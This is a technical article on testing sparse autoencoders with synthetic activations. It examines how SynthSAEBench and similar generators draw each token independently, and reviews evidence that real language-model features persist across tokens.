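# Independent Sampling and Sequential Dependence of Features Across Tokens in Tests of Sparse Dictionaries

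## What is a recovery test, and where does it assume independent tokens?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network used to study a larger one, most often a language model. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called an activation. The SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text or a citation, and that the model itself works with those same properties. The second hope is hard to check because nobody has a list of the properties that a real model represents. Researchers can get around this with a recovery test, in which they build artificial activations out of known parts, train an SAE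 on them and score how well it finds the parts. Usually, the experimenter draws each artificial activation at random, independently of the one before. In real text, activations at nearby tokens are related, since a passage in French tends to stay in French.

### Features, superposition and the autoencoder

The picture behind SAEs treats an activation as a weighted sum. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic, wrote it as

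x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the activation, each dᵢ is a direction of unit length, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in x, and b is a constant offset. A feature is then a property that the model represents by one such direction, with a strength at every token that is zero where the property is absent. Researchers call the claim that models store properties this way the linear representation hypothesis. It probably does not hold for every property.

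A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. A model can fit in far more if each pair is allowed to overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active on any one token, but it does make decoding harder. Measuring an activation along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature, and those small contributions can add up to what looks like a faint firing of an absent feature.

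An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes strengths from the activation, and the decoder adds up directions according to those strengths:

f = σ(W(x − b) + e)

x̂ = V f + b

W and V are weight matrices, b and e are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative or small values to zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a learned unit of the dictionary, and the matching column of V is that latent's direction. With more latents than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to write the same x, so something has to pick one out, and the designers' choice is sparsity. The older kind of SAE minimises

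‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|

in which the first term is the reconstruction loss and the second, the L1 penalty, pushes strengths towards zero. A TopK SAE does without the penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero. The number of latents active on one token is the L0, and the same word serves for the number of active features.

Researchers can compute an SAE's reconstruction loss and L0 on a real model, but neither number shows whether the latents match the model's own features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure to guide their work, as test loss does in ordinary machine learning, but found none satisfactory. The field has since relied on proxies, such as how well a language model can predict where a latent will fire from a short description of it, or how well a few latents can sort texts by language.

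The proxies also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard suite, and found two whose scores fell during training at some settings. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on real activations while holding either the directions or the firing patterns at or near random values. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.69 on classification from a few latents, compared with 0.72. Because these proxies barely separate trained dictionaries from half-random ones, a high score on them is weak evidence of recovery.

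Planting the features avoids the problem. In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran an early test of this kind for SAEs at Conjecture, an AI safety company, with twice as many planted features as dimensions. They were slightly surprised that a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty found directions close to the planted ones, even with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder could reconstruct its inputs well and still recover the features badly, and such tests are worth running because they can reveal this failure.

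### How SynthSAEBench builds an activation

Many later papers on SAE design used their own small synthetic data sets, which made their results hard to compare. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offered a larger, standard one. The independence assumption is in the generator's random draws and is easy to miss in a summary, so it helps to follow the generator step by step.

The test starts with a fixed set of 16,384 planted directions in 768 dimensions. They are random unit vectors that 100 steps of optimisation have pushed slightly apart. On average, a direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, would overlap to about the same degree.

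To make one activation, the generator draws a vector g with one number for each feature, from a Gaussian distribution with correlation matrix R:

g ~ N(0, R), with R = FFᵀ + diag(δ)

F is a matrix with 16,384 rows and 25 columns, filled once with random entries of typical size 0.1, and δ adds to the diagonal so that every gᵢ has variance 1. Two features whose rows in F point the same way tend to have high values of g together. This effect is mild at the standard settings, where the correlation between a randomly chosen pair is around 0.05, positive or negative.

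Thresholds then turn g into firings. Feature i has a firing rate pᵢ, and it fires when gᵢ exceeds

τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A feature with a rate of 40% has a threshold of 0.25, and one with a rate of 0.05% has a threshold of 3.29. Statisticians know this device as a Gaussian copula. It lets the designer fix each feature's rate and still have the features correlate. The standard rates run between those two values along a power law, as word frequencies do, so that a few features are common and most are rare.

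Every firing feature next receives a strength from a rectified Gaussian,

cᵢ = zᵢ · max(0, μᵢ + σᵢ εᵢ)

where zᵢ is 1 if the feature fires and 0 otherwise, and εᵢ is standard normal noise. The mean μᵢ falls from 5.0 for the commonest feature to 4.0 for the rarest. The spread σᵢ differs from feature to feature and is mostly below 1.

The generator then applies hierarchy constraints to 10,880 of the features, which it arranges in 128 trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root. A child can fire only when its parent does, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". When several siblings would fire at once, the generator keeps one at random and silences the others. A child's strength also scales with its parent's. These rules would make children fire less often than intended, so the generator raises their rates beforehand to compensate approximately.

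The activation itself is the weighted sum

x = Σᵢ cᵢ dᵢ + b

with a fixed offset b of length 0.5. On average 34 features are active in it, an L0 of 34. The lengths of the resulting vectors have about the same mean and spread as those in one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model.

An SAE receives only x during training. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features, because SAEs trained on real models presumably also have fewer latents than there are true features. Training uses 200 million activations and takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU.

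### Scores and results

The benchmark has two main scores for recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different planted feature so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, and the MCC is the average over the M pairs:

MCC = (1/M) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

Here wⱼ is the unit direction of the latent, dᵢ is the unit direction of the feature it is paired with, and M is the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller. An SAE with 4,096 latents can therefore score 1 by finding 4,096 features exactly, and Chanin built an oracle that does this as a control. In practice the floor is above zero because, with so many planted directions, even a random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest one.

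The F1 score measures how well each latent's firings detect the planted feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Suppose a feature is present in 1,000 activations and its latent fires on 1,200, of which 900 are correct. Precision is then 0.75, recall 0.90 and F1 about 0.82. The benchmark reports the average F1 over all latents.

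Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE. The standard type uses the L1 penalty. BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch, so some activations may use more latents than others, and JumpReLU learns a firing threshold. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first 128 latents, then the first 512, and so on, which pushes general features to the front of the dictionary. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next. The benchmark's documentation page, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, gives the scores at an L0 of 25, which is roughly the number of active features among the 4,096 most common.

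| SAE type | F1 | MCC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| Standard L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

Variance explained measures reconstruction, and it ranks the SAEs quite differently from the two recovery scores, MCC and F1. Matching Pursuit reconstructs best but has the worst F1. Matryoshka leads on both recovery scores but comes second to last on reconstruction. Reconstruction is the only one of the three that can be measured on a real model, and choosing by it would select the worst detector of the five. Part of the explanation is that when fewer dimensions crowded the planted features together, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance while its MCC and F1 fell, so it was apparently using chance overlaps between directions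 to fit the vectors. The choice of L0 also matters, since BatchTopK's F1 rises to 0.82 at an L0 of 20.

The best SAE F1 was about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the true firings, reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they have labels and a tuned threshold for every feature and the SAE has neither. Still, it shows that a single synthetic activation contains nearly all the information needed to detect its common features. The SAEs' shortfall on this benchmark therefore comes from failing to learn the right dictionary and encoder, and very probably not from lacking access to neighbouring activations.

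### Where independence enters

Let t number the activations in the order in which the generator produces them. The Gaussian vector for activation t is

g(t) = F ε(t) + √δ ⊙ η(t)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, ε(t) consists of 25 standard normal numbers and η(t) of 16,384 more. F and δ are the same for every activation, and they carry the correlations between features. Both ε(t) and η(t) are new each time. The noise in the strengths is new as well, and so is the lottery among siblings. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to t − 1, and so the probability of a whole series is a plain product:

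P(x(1), …, x(T)) = P(x(1)) × … × P(x(T))

Under independent sampling, whether a feature has just fired has no bearing on whether it fires next. A feature with a rate of one in a thousand still has a one in a thousand chance of being present in the next activation after it has appeared in one. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues found a feature in their one-layer model that seemed to respond to every token of a string in base64, a way of writing binary data as text. If activations were sampled independently, a feature with a rate of one in a thousand would practically never fire ten times in a row.

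The generator's documentation, Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, confirms this. The function that produces activations takes the number wanted, but no text position or previous state. The options cover firing rates, correlations, hierarchy, overlap between directions, and strengths. A user could in principle add memory, since the software accepts custom functions that modify a whole batch of strengths at once, but the documented examples only relate features within the same activation.

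Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list the limitations of their generator in an appendix: some concepts may not be linear directions, the correlations and hierarchy are simplified, nobody knows the right number of features or amount of overlap for a real model, and there may be "unknown unknowns". The list does not mention independence between activations. The remark about simplified correlations could be stretched to include it, but those correlations and the hierarchy all operate within a single vector. The paper's robustness checks vary the number of dimensions, the strength and rank of the correlations, the firing rates, the spread of strengths and the depth of the hierarchy, but none makes one activation depend on another. The broad ranking holds across these checks, with Matryoshka usually ahead on recovery and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction.

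The omission is understandable because all five SAE types encode one activation at a time, and people who train them on real models commonly shuffle the activations first. Bricken and colleagues, for example, took 250 activations from each of 40 million contexts and shuffled them so that each training batch would mix many texts. A generator without memory is a reasonable imitation of such data. Determining whether it is also a fair test requires giving the generator a memory and comparing the results.

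### The same choice in other generators

Like SynthSAEBench, related tests sample each vector independently. For each vector, the 2022 test from Conjecture took a new sample from a correlated Gaussian, converted it into firing probabilities that decline from feature to feature, and used those to draw which features fired and how strongly. Its structure is close to that of SynthSAEBench without the hierarchy.

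In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) wanted to show that features that several SAEs find are more likely to be real. They planted 512 features in 256 dimensions and divided them into 12 groups. For each data point, their generator picks an active group at random, then picks three features within it, favouring the common ones, and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. That procedure would make three features active, but the paper reports 36, which is three from each of the 12 groups. Either way, the groups can only create correlations between features of the same data point, because the generator picks again for each new one.

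The generator of Korznikov and colleagues is simpler but in one way harder, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature fires independently of the others, even within the same vector, and has a log-normal strength. When the firing rates differed widely, as they do in practice, three of the four SAE types recovered 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance, and a TopK SAE recovered 43%. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 features in 50 dimensions and activates exactly five, chosen uniformly at random, for each sample.

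All five generators draw each vector independently of the others, though they differ in nearly everything else, including the number of features, the distribution of strengths and whether features correlate. Five generators are too few to show that the whole field does this, but they include an early example and the current standard benchmark.

### Dependence on one token and dependence between tokens

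The phrase "realistic correlations", when applied to a benchmark, may cover only dependence within a token and not dependence between tokens. Dependence within a token relates features of the same activation. For example, "dog" is present whenever "golden retriever" is. Dependence between tokens relates the features of one activation to those of another in the same text. If zᵢ(t) records whether feature i fires at token t, within-token dependence concerns the covariance of zᵢ(t) and zⱼ(t), and between-token dependence concerns the covariance of zᵢ(t) and zⱼ(t + τ) at a nonzero distance τ. In SynthSAEBench, many within-token covariances are nonzero, but all between-token covariances are zero.

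Neither form of dependence implies the other. A generator could make each feature tend to stay on once it has come on, without any feature influencing another, which would be the reverse of SynthSAEBench. Dependence across tokens can also link two different features i and j. Bricken and colleagues describe chains in which one feature makes certain tokens more likely, and those tokens, if they appear, activate another feature at the next step.

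Dependence between tokens takes several shapes, which a short text can illustrate:

> Marie opened the letter, frowned, read on and began to laugh. "Quelle surprise," said Marie.

A feature for French text would be active on all the tokens of "Quelle surprise" and on none before. It persists, meaning that its presence at one token makes its presence at the following tokens much more likely than its overall rate would suggest. A feature for the name Marie behaves differently. It fires on the first word, goes quiet for more than a dozen tokens and fires again at the end. It recurs: the second firing is no accident, because a text that has mentioned Marie is likely to mention her again, but nothing needs to have been active in between. Marie's mood, finally, evolves. A feature for displeasure at "frowned" gives way to one for amusement at "laugh", and what comes later depends on what came earlier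 without repeating it. (Whether a given model has exactly these features is an empirical matter.)

Shuffling the tokens of this text with those of a million others, while keeping each token's activation unchanged, preserves how often each feature fires, how strongly it fires, and which other features fire with it on the same token. It removes the run of French, the return of Marie and the change of mood. A generator that draws each token independently produces data like this. Features can still fire twice in a row or return after a pause, but only as often as would happen by chance given their rates.

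Real activations also have structure across tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, could explain up to 80% of an activation's variance from the 500 tokens before it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the signal along a feature's direction stays raised after the feature fires, for some features much longer than for others. But *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that the latents that stand for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions across a context, a pattern closer to Marie's name than to the run of French.

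## How strongly do features in language models depend on earlier tokens?

Researchers have measured dependence between tokens in two ways, and both show that real activations depart from independent sampling. Some researchers compare whole activations, which requires no dictionary but does not separate the features. Others follow the directions of individual SAE latents, which gives a figure for each feature but introduces the SAE's own errors. The size of the dependence is less certain than it appears from the headline figures, because several of the estimators also measure effects unrelated to features lasting from token to token.

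### Whole activations at different positions

Lubana and colleagues took activations from Gemma-2-2B and from Llama-3.1-8B, a model made by Meta, while the models read samples of the Pile, a large public collection of English text. They first estimated how many directions the activations occupy at a given position. For position t, they collected the activations of M different texts at that position, scaled each to length 1, and computed a quantity that simplifies to

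d(t) = 1 / (average of (xᵢ · xⱼ)² over all pairs i ≠ j)

where xᵢ is the activation from text i. If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, d(t) equals k. If they all point nearly the same way, it is close to 1. In both models the estimate rose steadily with position. As a control, Lubana and colleagues built a stationary surrogate, which is artificial data whose statistics do not change with position. They made it by putting the activations of each text in random order, and the estimate then stayed nearly constant.

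The control confirms that the rise is related to position. But the rise is not evidence of dependence between tokens, because every pair in the formula comes from two different texts. If each activation were drawn independently from a distribution that widens with position, d(t) would still rise. Such a change in distribution is called non-stationarity, and it can occur whether or not activations depend on earlier tokens.

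Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as growth in the number of concepts needed to explain an activation, but the estimate does not establish that either. Suppose every activation contains exactly one feature, chosen with equal probability from 10 perpendicular features at the tenth token and from 100 at the five-hundredth. Then d(t) rises from 10 to 100 while the L0 remains 1. Features may well vary more between texts as the texts go on, so a rising dimension does not show that each later token has more features.

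The absolute level of d(t) is even less informative. In Lubana and colleagues' conference version, the axis for Gemma-2-2B on web text runs from about 90 to 120 in one plot and from about 4 to 9 in another. The most likely reason is a difference in preprocessing, since subtracting an offset common to all activations can greatly raise the estimate.

In a second measurement, which does compare tokens of the same text, Lubana and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between activations at evenly spaced positions and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. Even at a fixed distance, this autocorrelation varied noticeably with position. This measurement uses a different surrogate, which replaces each similarity with the average over all positions at the same distance and so does not vary with position. It is a fair reference for change with position, but it cannot show whether the average similarity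 at each distance is more than chance, because it keeps that average.

Unrelated activations can have a high cosine similarity by chance. For example, if an offset shared by all activations accounts for half of their squared length, two activations with nothing else in common have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Comparing tokens at the same two positions in unrelated texts would show how much of the autocorrelation comes from this chance similarity.

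### How much of an activation its past can express

The 80% of variance mentioned earlier, for a context of 500 tokens, comes from a third measurement. Take an activation x at position t and the w activations before it. All weighted sums of those w vectors form a subspace with at most w dimensions, and the projection Px is the point in it closest to x. After subtracting a mean activation from everything, Lubana and colleagues computed

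explained(t, w) = Σ_d var((Px)_d) / Σ_d var(x_d)

where d runs over the coordinates of the activation and the variances are taken across texts. A value of 1 means that past activations can reproduce the current one exactly.

Some of that must come from the number of dimensions alone. On average, a random subspace of w dimensions contains a fraction w/D of the squared length of a random vector in D dimensions. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would explain about 22% even if the tokens were unrelated. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, they would explain about 12%. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline of random directions, which addresses this effect, and a second baseline for the first token.

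The measured values are well above w/D, most clearly for short contexts. Lubana and colleagues fitted the curves 1.31 − 1.58 n^−0.17 and 1.35 − 1.52 n^−0.14 to the two models, where n is the position and so roughly the number of tokens available. At n = 40 the curves give 0.47 and 0.44, compared with 0.02 or less for random directions. At n = 500 they give 0.76 and 0.71.

Random directions are too weak a baseline, because real activations do not vary equally in all dimensions. If they varied in only 400 of the 2,304 dimensions, 500 activations from unrelated texts would normally be enough to reproduce any activation exactly. The right baseline is a window of activations from another text, which has the same uneven spread but no connection with the target. Neither of the plotted baselines is of this kind, so we can't tell how much of the 80% is due to the text's own past and how much to the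 general shape of the activation space.

The 80% is also best treated as an upper bound on what a linear combination of past activations could predict. The projection fits up to 500 weights to each activation x, using x itself. A predictor would have to set its weights before x is known, so it would do worse.

### The persistence of single features

Luo and colleagues point out that different features can produce the same correlation between whole activations in two texts. So a benchmark designer who wants to plant features with realistic dependence on earlier tokens needs figures for each feature. Luo and colleagues obtained some by training BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

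Let p_j(t) be the projection of the activation at token t onto latent j's direction. The persistence score at a lag of τ tokens is

R_j(τ) = (E[p_j(t + τ) | j fires at t] − E[p_j]) / (E[p_j(t) | j fires at t] − E[p_j])

The denominator is how far the projection rises above its overall average when the latent fires, and the numerator is how far above average it still is τ tokens later. If the average is 2 and the projection is 12 when the latent fires and 5 after 16 more tokens, then R_j(16) = (5 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 3/10. The score is 1 if the whole rise remains and 0 if none of it does. In data from an independent generator such as SynthSAEBench, the expected score is 0 at every lag.

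Luo and colleagues computed the score at eight lags from 1 to 512 tokens. They kept only latents that fired at least 256 times, had at least 64 usable firings at every lag and rose clearly above their average when they fired. The median score was high at a lag of 1 and declined from there, but was still clearly above 0 at 512 tokens.

Their control is a text made by joining sentences from different Pile documents, with no two neighbouring sentences from the same one, so that each sentence is coherent but the whole text is not. On this text the score fell to about 0 well before the longest lag. A power law, R proportional to τ^−β, summarises the difference, with β around 0.32 for real documents and between 0.87 and 0.92 for joined sentences. At a lag of 16, an exponent of 0.32 leaves about 41% of the score at a lag of 1, while an exponent of 0.9 leaves about 8%.

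This comparison isolates the contribution of the document. The control's tokens are still not independent, because at a lag of 1 most pairs lie within one sentence and keep any dependence between them. The comparison also helps test whether position explains the scores. A latent that fires mostly late in texts, along a direction whose projection drifts upwards with position, could score above 0 without depending on earlier tokens. Joined sentences have positions too, but their score still falls to about 0, so drift with position alone probably does not produce the long tail.

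### Lasting and coming back

A high score at a long lag can mean that a feature stayed active throughout, or that it stopped being active and then became active again, as with Marie's name in the earlier example. Linguists call the tendency of words and topics to cluster in certain texts "burstiness".

Burstiness can produce a positive R_j even when a feature's firing at one token has no effect on its firing at the next. For example, a feature might occur in one text in ten and fire at 10% of the tokens there, independently each time. Its overall rate is 1%, but after one firing the chance of another at any later token of the same text is 10%. If its strength is constant and other features don't interfere, R_j is (0.10 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.09, at every lag. The measured median falls with distance, so differences between texts cannot be the whole explanation, though they may account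 for much of what remains at 512 tokens. The designer of a generator could model these differences just by drawing a topic for each text, but would need features that switch on and stay on to model dependence from one token to the next.

Counting unbroken runs of firing separates the two better. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) does this for 1,000 latents in each layer of several models, using 2,722 samples from each corpus, cut to between 150 and 225 tokens. Each latent's persistence is an average over its firing episodes. In all the models, latents in deeper layers tend to be more persistent. The rise is steepest in the earlier half of the layers, and in the final quarter persistence stays level or drops a little. The mean for a layer depends heavily on a few latents with very long episodes. A single figure for the persistence of features would therefore be misleading, because persistence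 varies both between layers and between latents in the same layer.

Runs also break for reasons that have little to do with the model. A weakly present feature can drop out for a token because it falls below the threshold in a JumpReLU SAE or outside the top k in a TopK SAE. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* finds that, for a typical latent, 5 to 11% of episodes resume after a gap of exactly one token. Under independent sampling, a latent that fires on one token in a thousand would do so about 0.1% of the time. Treating these interrupted runs as single episodes increases a layer's mean persistence by 10 to 44% but leaves the pattern across layers much the same. Counts of unbroken runs therefore understate how long features last. One-token gaps are too short to include recurrence over longer distances, such as when a name returns a paragraph later.

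### When one feature's persistence belongs to another

R_j uses projections, which in superposition also pick up other active features. If the planted-feature picture is right, and leaving out the constant offset, the projection onto direction j is

p_j(t) = c_j(t) + Σ_{i≠j} c_i(t) (dᵢ · dⱼ)

where c_i(t) is the strength of feature i. Suppose that a feature for the word "penalty" has strength 5 and lasts one token, and that a feature for football has strength 10 and lasts the whole article. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and both features are rare enough for their overall averages to be near 0. At the word "penalty" the projection is 5 + 2 = 7. At later tokens it is 2, all of it from football. The score for "penalty" comes out at 2/7, or 0.29, although the feature itself is gone after one token.

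Joining sentences from different documents does not solve this problem, because it also cuts the football feature short, so the score for "penalty" falls just as it would if "penalty" had been persistent. Random overlaps are negative as often as positive, so they would largely cancel in a median over many latents, but overlaps between related features need not cancel. Subtracting the contributions of the other active latents from p_j before computing the score would be a more direct control, to the extent that the SAE detects those latents correctly.

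In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the two latents in a pair lie along almost the same line. When the second latent fires, it lowers the projection onto the first one's direction, so R_j for the first partly measures the behaviour of the second.

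The other experiment by Luo and colleagues happens to deal with part of the overlap problem. They added the latent strengths from τ tokens earlier to an SAE's reconstruction of the current activation:

x̂_new(t) = x̂(t) + V (w ⊙ f(t − τ))

V holds the latents' directions, f holds their strengths, and w holds one weight per latent, fitted on 200 documents. The score is the share of squared reconstruction error that this context correction removes on 100 other documents. Since x̂(t) already includes the latents active at token t, a football latent active there leaves little error to correct from its overlap with "penalty". The table gives the results at a lag of 1.

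| Model | SAE type | Error removed | Mean weight | Positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.068 | 76% |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.087 | 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | about 0.40% | 0.068 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | about 0.40% | 0.091 | 82% |

The correction still removed 0.22% and 0.13% of the error on Pythia-160M at a lag of 32, but on Gemma-2-2B the gain had shrunk to about 0.02% by a lag of 16. Luo and colleagues also refitted the weights with latent strengths from joined sentences, keeping the real documents as targets. The correction then made the reconstruction slightly worse, and the mean weights were within 0.001 of zero. The gain therefore comes from the real preceding text, not from the extra parameters alone.

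The gain is small. For a latent that fired with strength 10, a mean weight of 0.068 adds less than 0.7 on average to the next token's reconstruction. If an SAE leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, removing 0.89% of the error recovers less than 0.2% of the variance. The dependence between features may be larger than this gain suggests, because if a feature lasts for fifty tokens and the SAE detects it on every one, its past leaves no error to correct. The experiment measures only the information in past strengths that the SAE failed to extract from the current activation, and only along the same directions. A dictionary meant for reconstruction has little to gain from that information. Some of the positive weights could also come from overlap with features missing from the dictionary.

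### Latents that track position and context

Some latents vary regularly with token position. Sun and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens, projected its activations onto the directions of the frequently firing latents, and computed each projection's rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input. They classed a latent as tracking one of these distances when the absolute correlation exceeded 0.4. Latents for sentence and paragraph position were prominent before layer 10, and latents for position in the whole context appeared throughout the model. Adding artificial line breaks did not disrupt the latents for paragraph position, which suggests that they follow the actual structure of the text.

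These latents illustrate why change with position and dependence on earlier tokens need separate treatment. A latent that tracks position in the whole context has similar strength at neighbouring tokens because their positions are similar. A generator could reproduce it by making the strength a function of t, with fresh noise at each token. A latent that tracks position within a sentence does depend on earlier tokens, because its strength depends on where the last sentence ended, which varies from text to text. This dependence resets at every full stop.

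Position can also affect the average over all latents. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, an online post about GPT-2 small, reports that the mean latent strength rises and falls about twice over the model's 1,024 positions in most layers, and about four times in layers 1 to 3. Removing or shuffling the model's position encoding eliminated this pattern but also worsened the model's predictions. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, while Gemma and Llama encode position differently, so the pattern may occur only in older models. In an abstract from 2025, Lubana and colleagues report that SAEs reconstruct activations and recover concepts less well as a text goes on.

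The latents that Sun and colleagues call context-binding fit the planted-feature picture worst. They occur mainly in middle layers and stay active over long stretches of text. Their meaning seems to depend on the text. For example, one pair of opposite latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one context, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent of a pair or the other and had a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same context, and 53 to 80% when they came from other contexts. Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that the latents have some fixed but very abstract meaning. If the binding is real, a direction can persist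 through a passage but mean something different in each text. A generator whose features have fixed meanings cannot reproduce this behaviour by making the features last longer.

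## Does a dictionary trained token by token assume that tokens are independent?

A standard SAE encodes each activation separately, and its training loss is the sum of a loss for each token. Lubana and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming that features are independent from token to token, which is false of real text. They are right about the loss, but an SAE trained with it can still have latents that stay active for many tokens, and most of the failures they attribute to the assumption need an additional cause.

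### Paying for a feature at every token

The complaint that an SAE ignores the relations between tokens was first made informally. A language model turns a text of 500 tokens into a table of 500 rows, one activation per row. Anyone given many such tables without explanation would soon notice that the rows are related. For example, a row from the middle of a long Chinese passage never comes directly after one from the middle of a long English passage. An SAE still compresses each row separately, which is an odd way to compress such a table.

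An L1 penalty applied token by token penalizes a persistent feature again at every token. Suppose that a feature for French text has strength 5 throughout a passage of 200 tokens. Its latent adds about 5λ to the loss at each token and 1,000λ over the passage, although the language of the passage is a single fact. A dictionary that could look back at earlier tokens might record the switch to French once, carry it forward, and use its other active latents to represent new information.

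The complaint also predicts a symptom. Take a latent whose direction does not overlap with any other active one, and let c be the strength of its feature in the activation. The SAE's loss for this latent is (c − f)² + λf, which is smallest at

f = max(0, c − λ/2)

With λ = 2, a feature whose strength is 1.3, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 over four tokens gets latent strengths of 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0. The latent switches on and off with no visible cause in the text, since the whole passage is in French. In a TopK SAE, the latent also switches off at any token where at least k other latents are stronger.

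The scattered firing of concept latents in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence because the model may represent the information unevenly across tokens. The paper cites findings that the activation at a full stop contains a summary of the preceding sentence, and that models collect information about an entity at the last token of its name. A feature that is strong only at such tokens would look scattered even in a perfect dictionary.

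The repeated cost might seem to push SAEs towards short-lived features. By itself it does not, because the benefit repeats as well: the French latent removes some reconstruction error at each of the 200 tokens. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model SAE training as a division of latents among features, with expected loss

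Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of activations that contain feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents devoted to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains. If every feature is simply on or off, with the same strength, the best use of N latents is one for each of the N most common features. How a feature's appearances are arranged in the text does not enter. A feature present at 1% of tokens is equally worth learning whether those tokens come in long runs or singly. Lasting features lose out only if they are weaker at each token than short-lived ones. That is plausible, since much of an activation has to do with the current word and the next, but it is a separate claim.

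A dictionary that combines information from many earlier positions may chain complicated calculations across them, which would leave researchers with a second opaque network to interpret.

### From a loss to a prior

Lubana and colleagues state the complaint in terms of probability. They borrow the idea from sparse coding, which neuroscientists use to describe images as sums of a few learned directions. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) sets out the usual form of the model, in which each data vector is a weighted sum of directions plus Gaussian noise, and the weights come from independent distributions concentrated near zero. Fitting the model means finding the most probable weights given the data.

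Let f(t) be the latent strengths at token t, V the matrix of directions and s² the variance of the noise, and ignore the constant offset. By Bayes' rule,

−log P(f(1), …, f(T) | x(1), …, x(T)) = (1/2s²) Σₜ ‖x(t) − V f(t)‖² − log P(f(1), …, f(T)) + constant

The SAE's loss on the same text is

Σₜ ‖x(t) − V f(t)‖² + λ Σₜ R(f(t))

where R is the sparsity penalty, for example the sum of the strengths. Dividing this loss by 2s² does not move its minimum, and it makes the reconstruction terms of the two expressions equal. The remaining terms then match if

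P(f(1), …, f(T)) ∝ exp(−(λ/2s²) Σₜ R(f(t))) = Πₜ exp(−(λ/2s²) R(f(t)))

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior has one factor for each token. The SAE's loss thus corresponds to a prior under which the latent strengths at different tokens are independent and have the same distribution (Proposition 4.1).

For example, suppose that a latent fires with strength 1 at ten tokens. The penalty is 10λ whether the ten tokens are consecutive or scattered, so the prior gives both patterns the same probability. A loss that favoured the run would need a term that links tokens, such as

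μ Σₜ |f(t) − f(t − 1)|

This adds 2μ for the unbroken run, which rises and falls once, and 20μ for ten isolated firings. With such a term, the prior is no longer a product of one factor per token.

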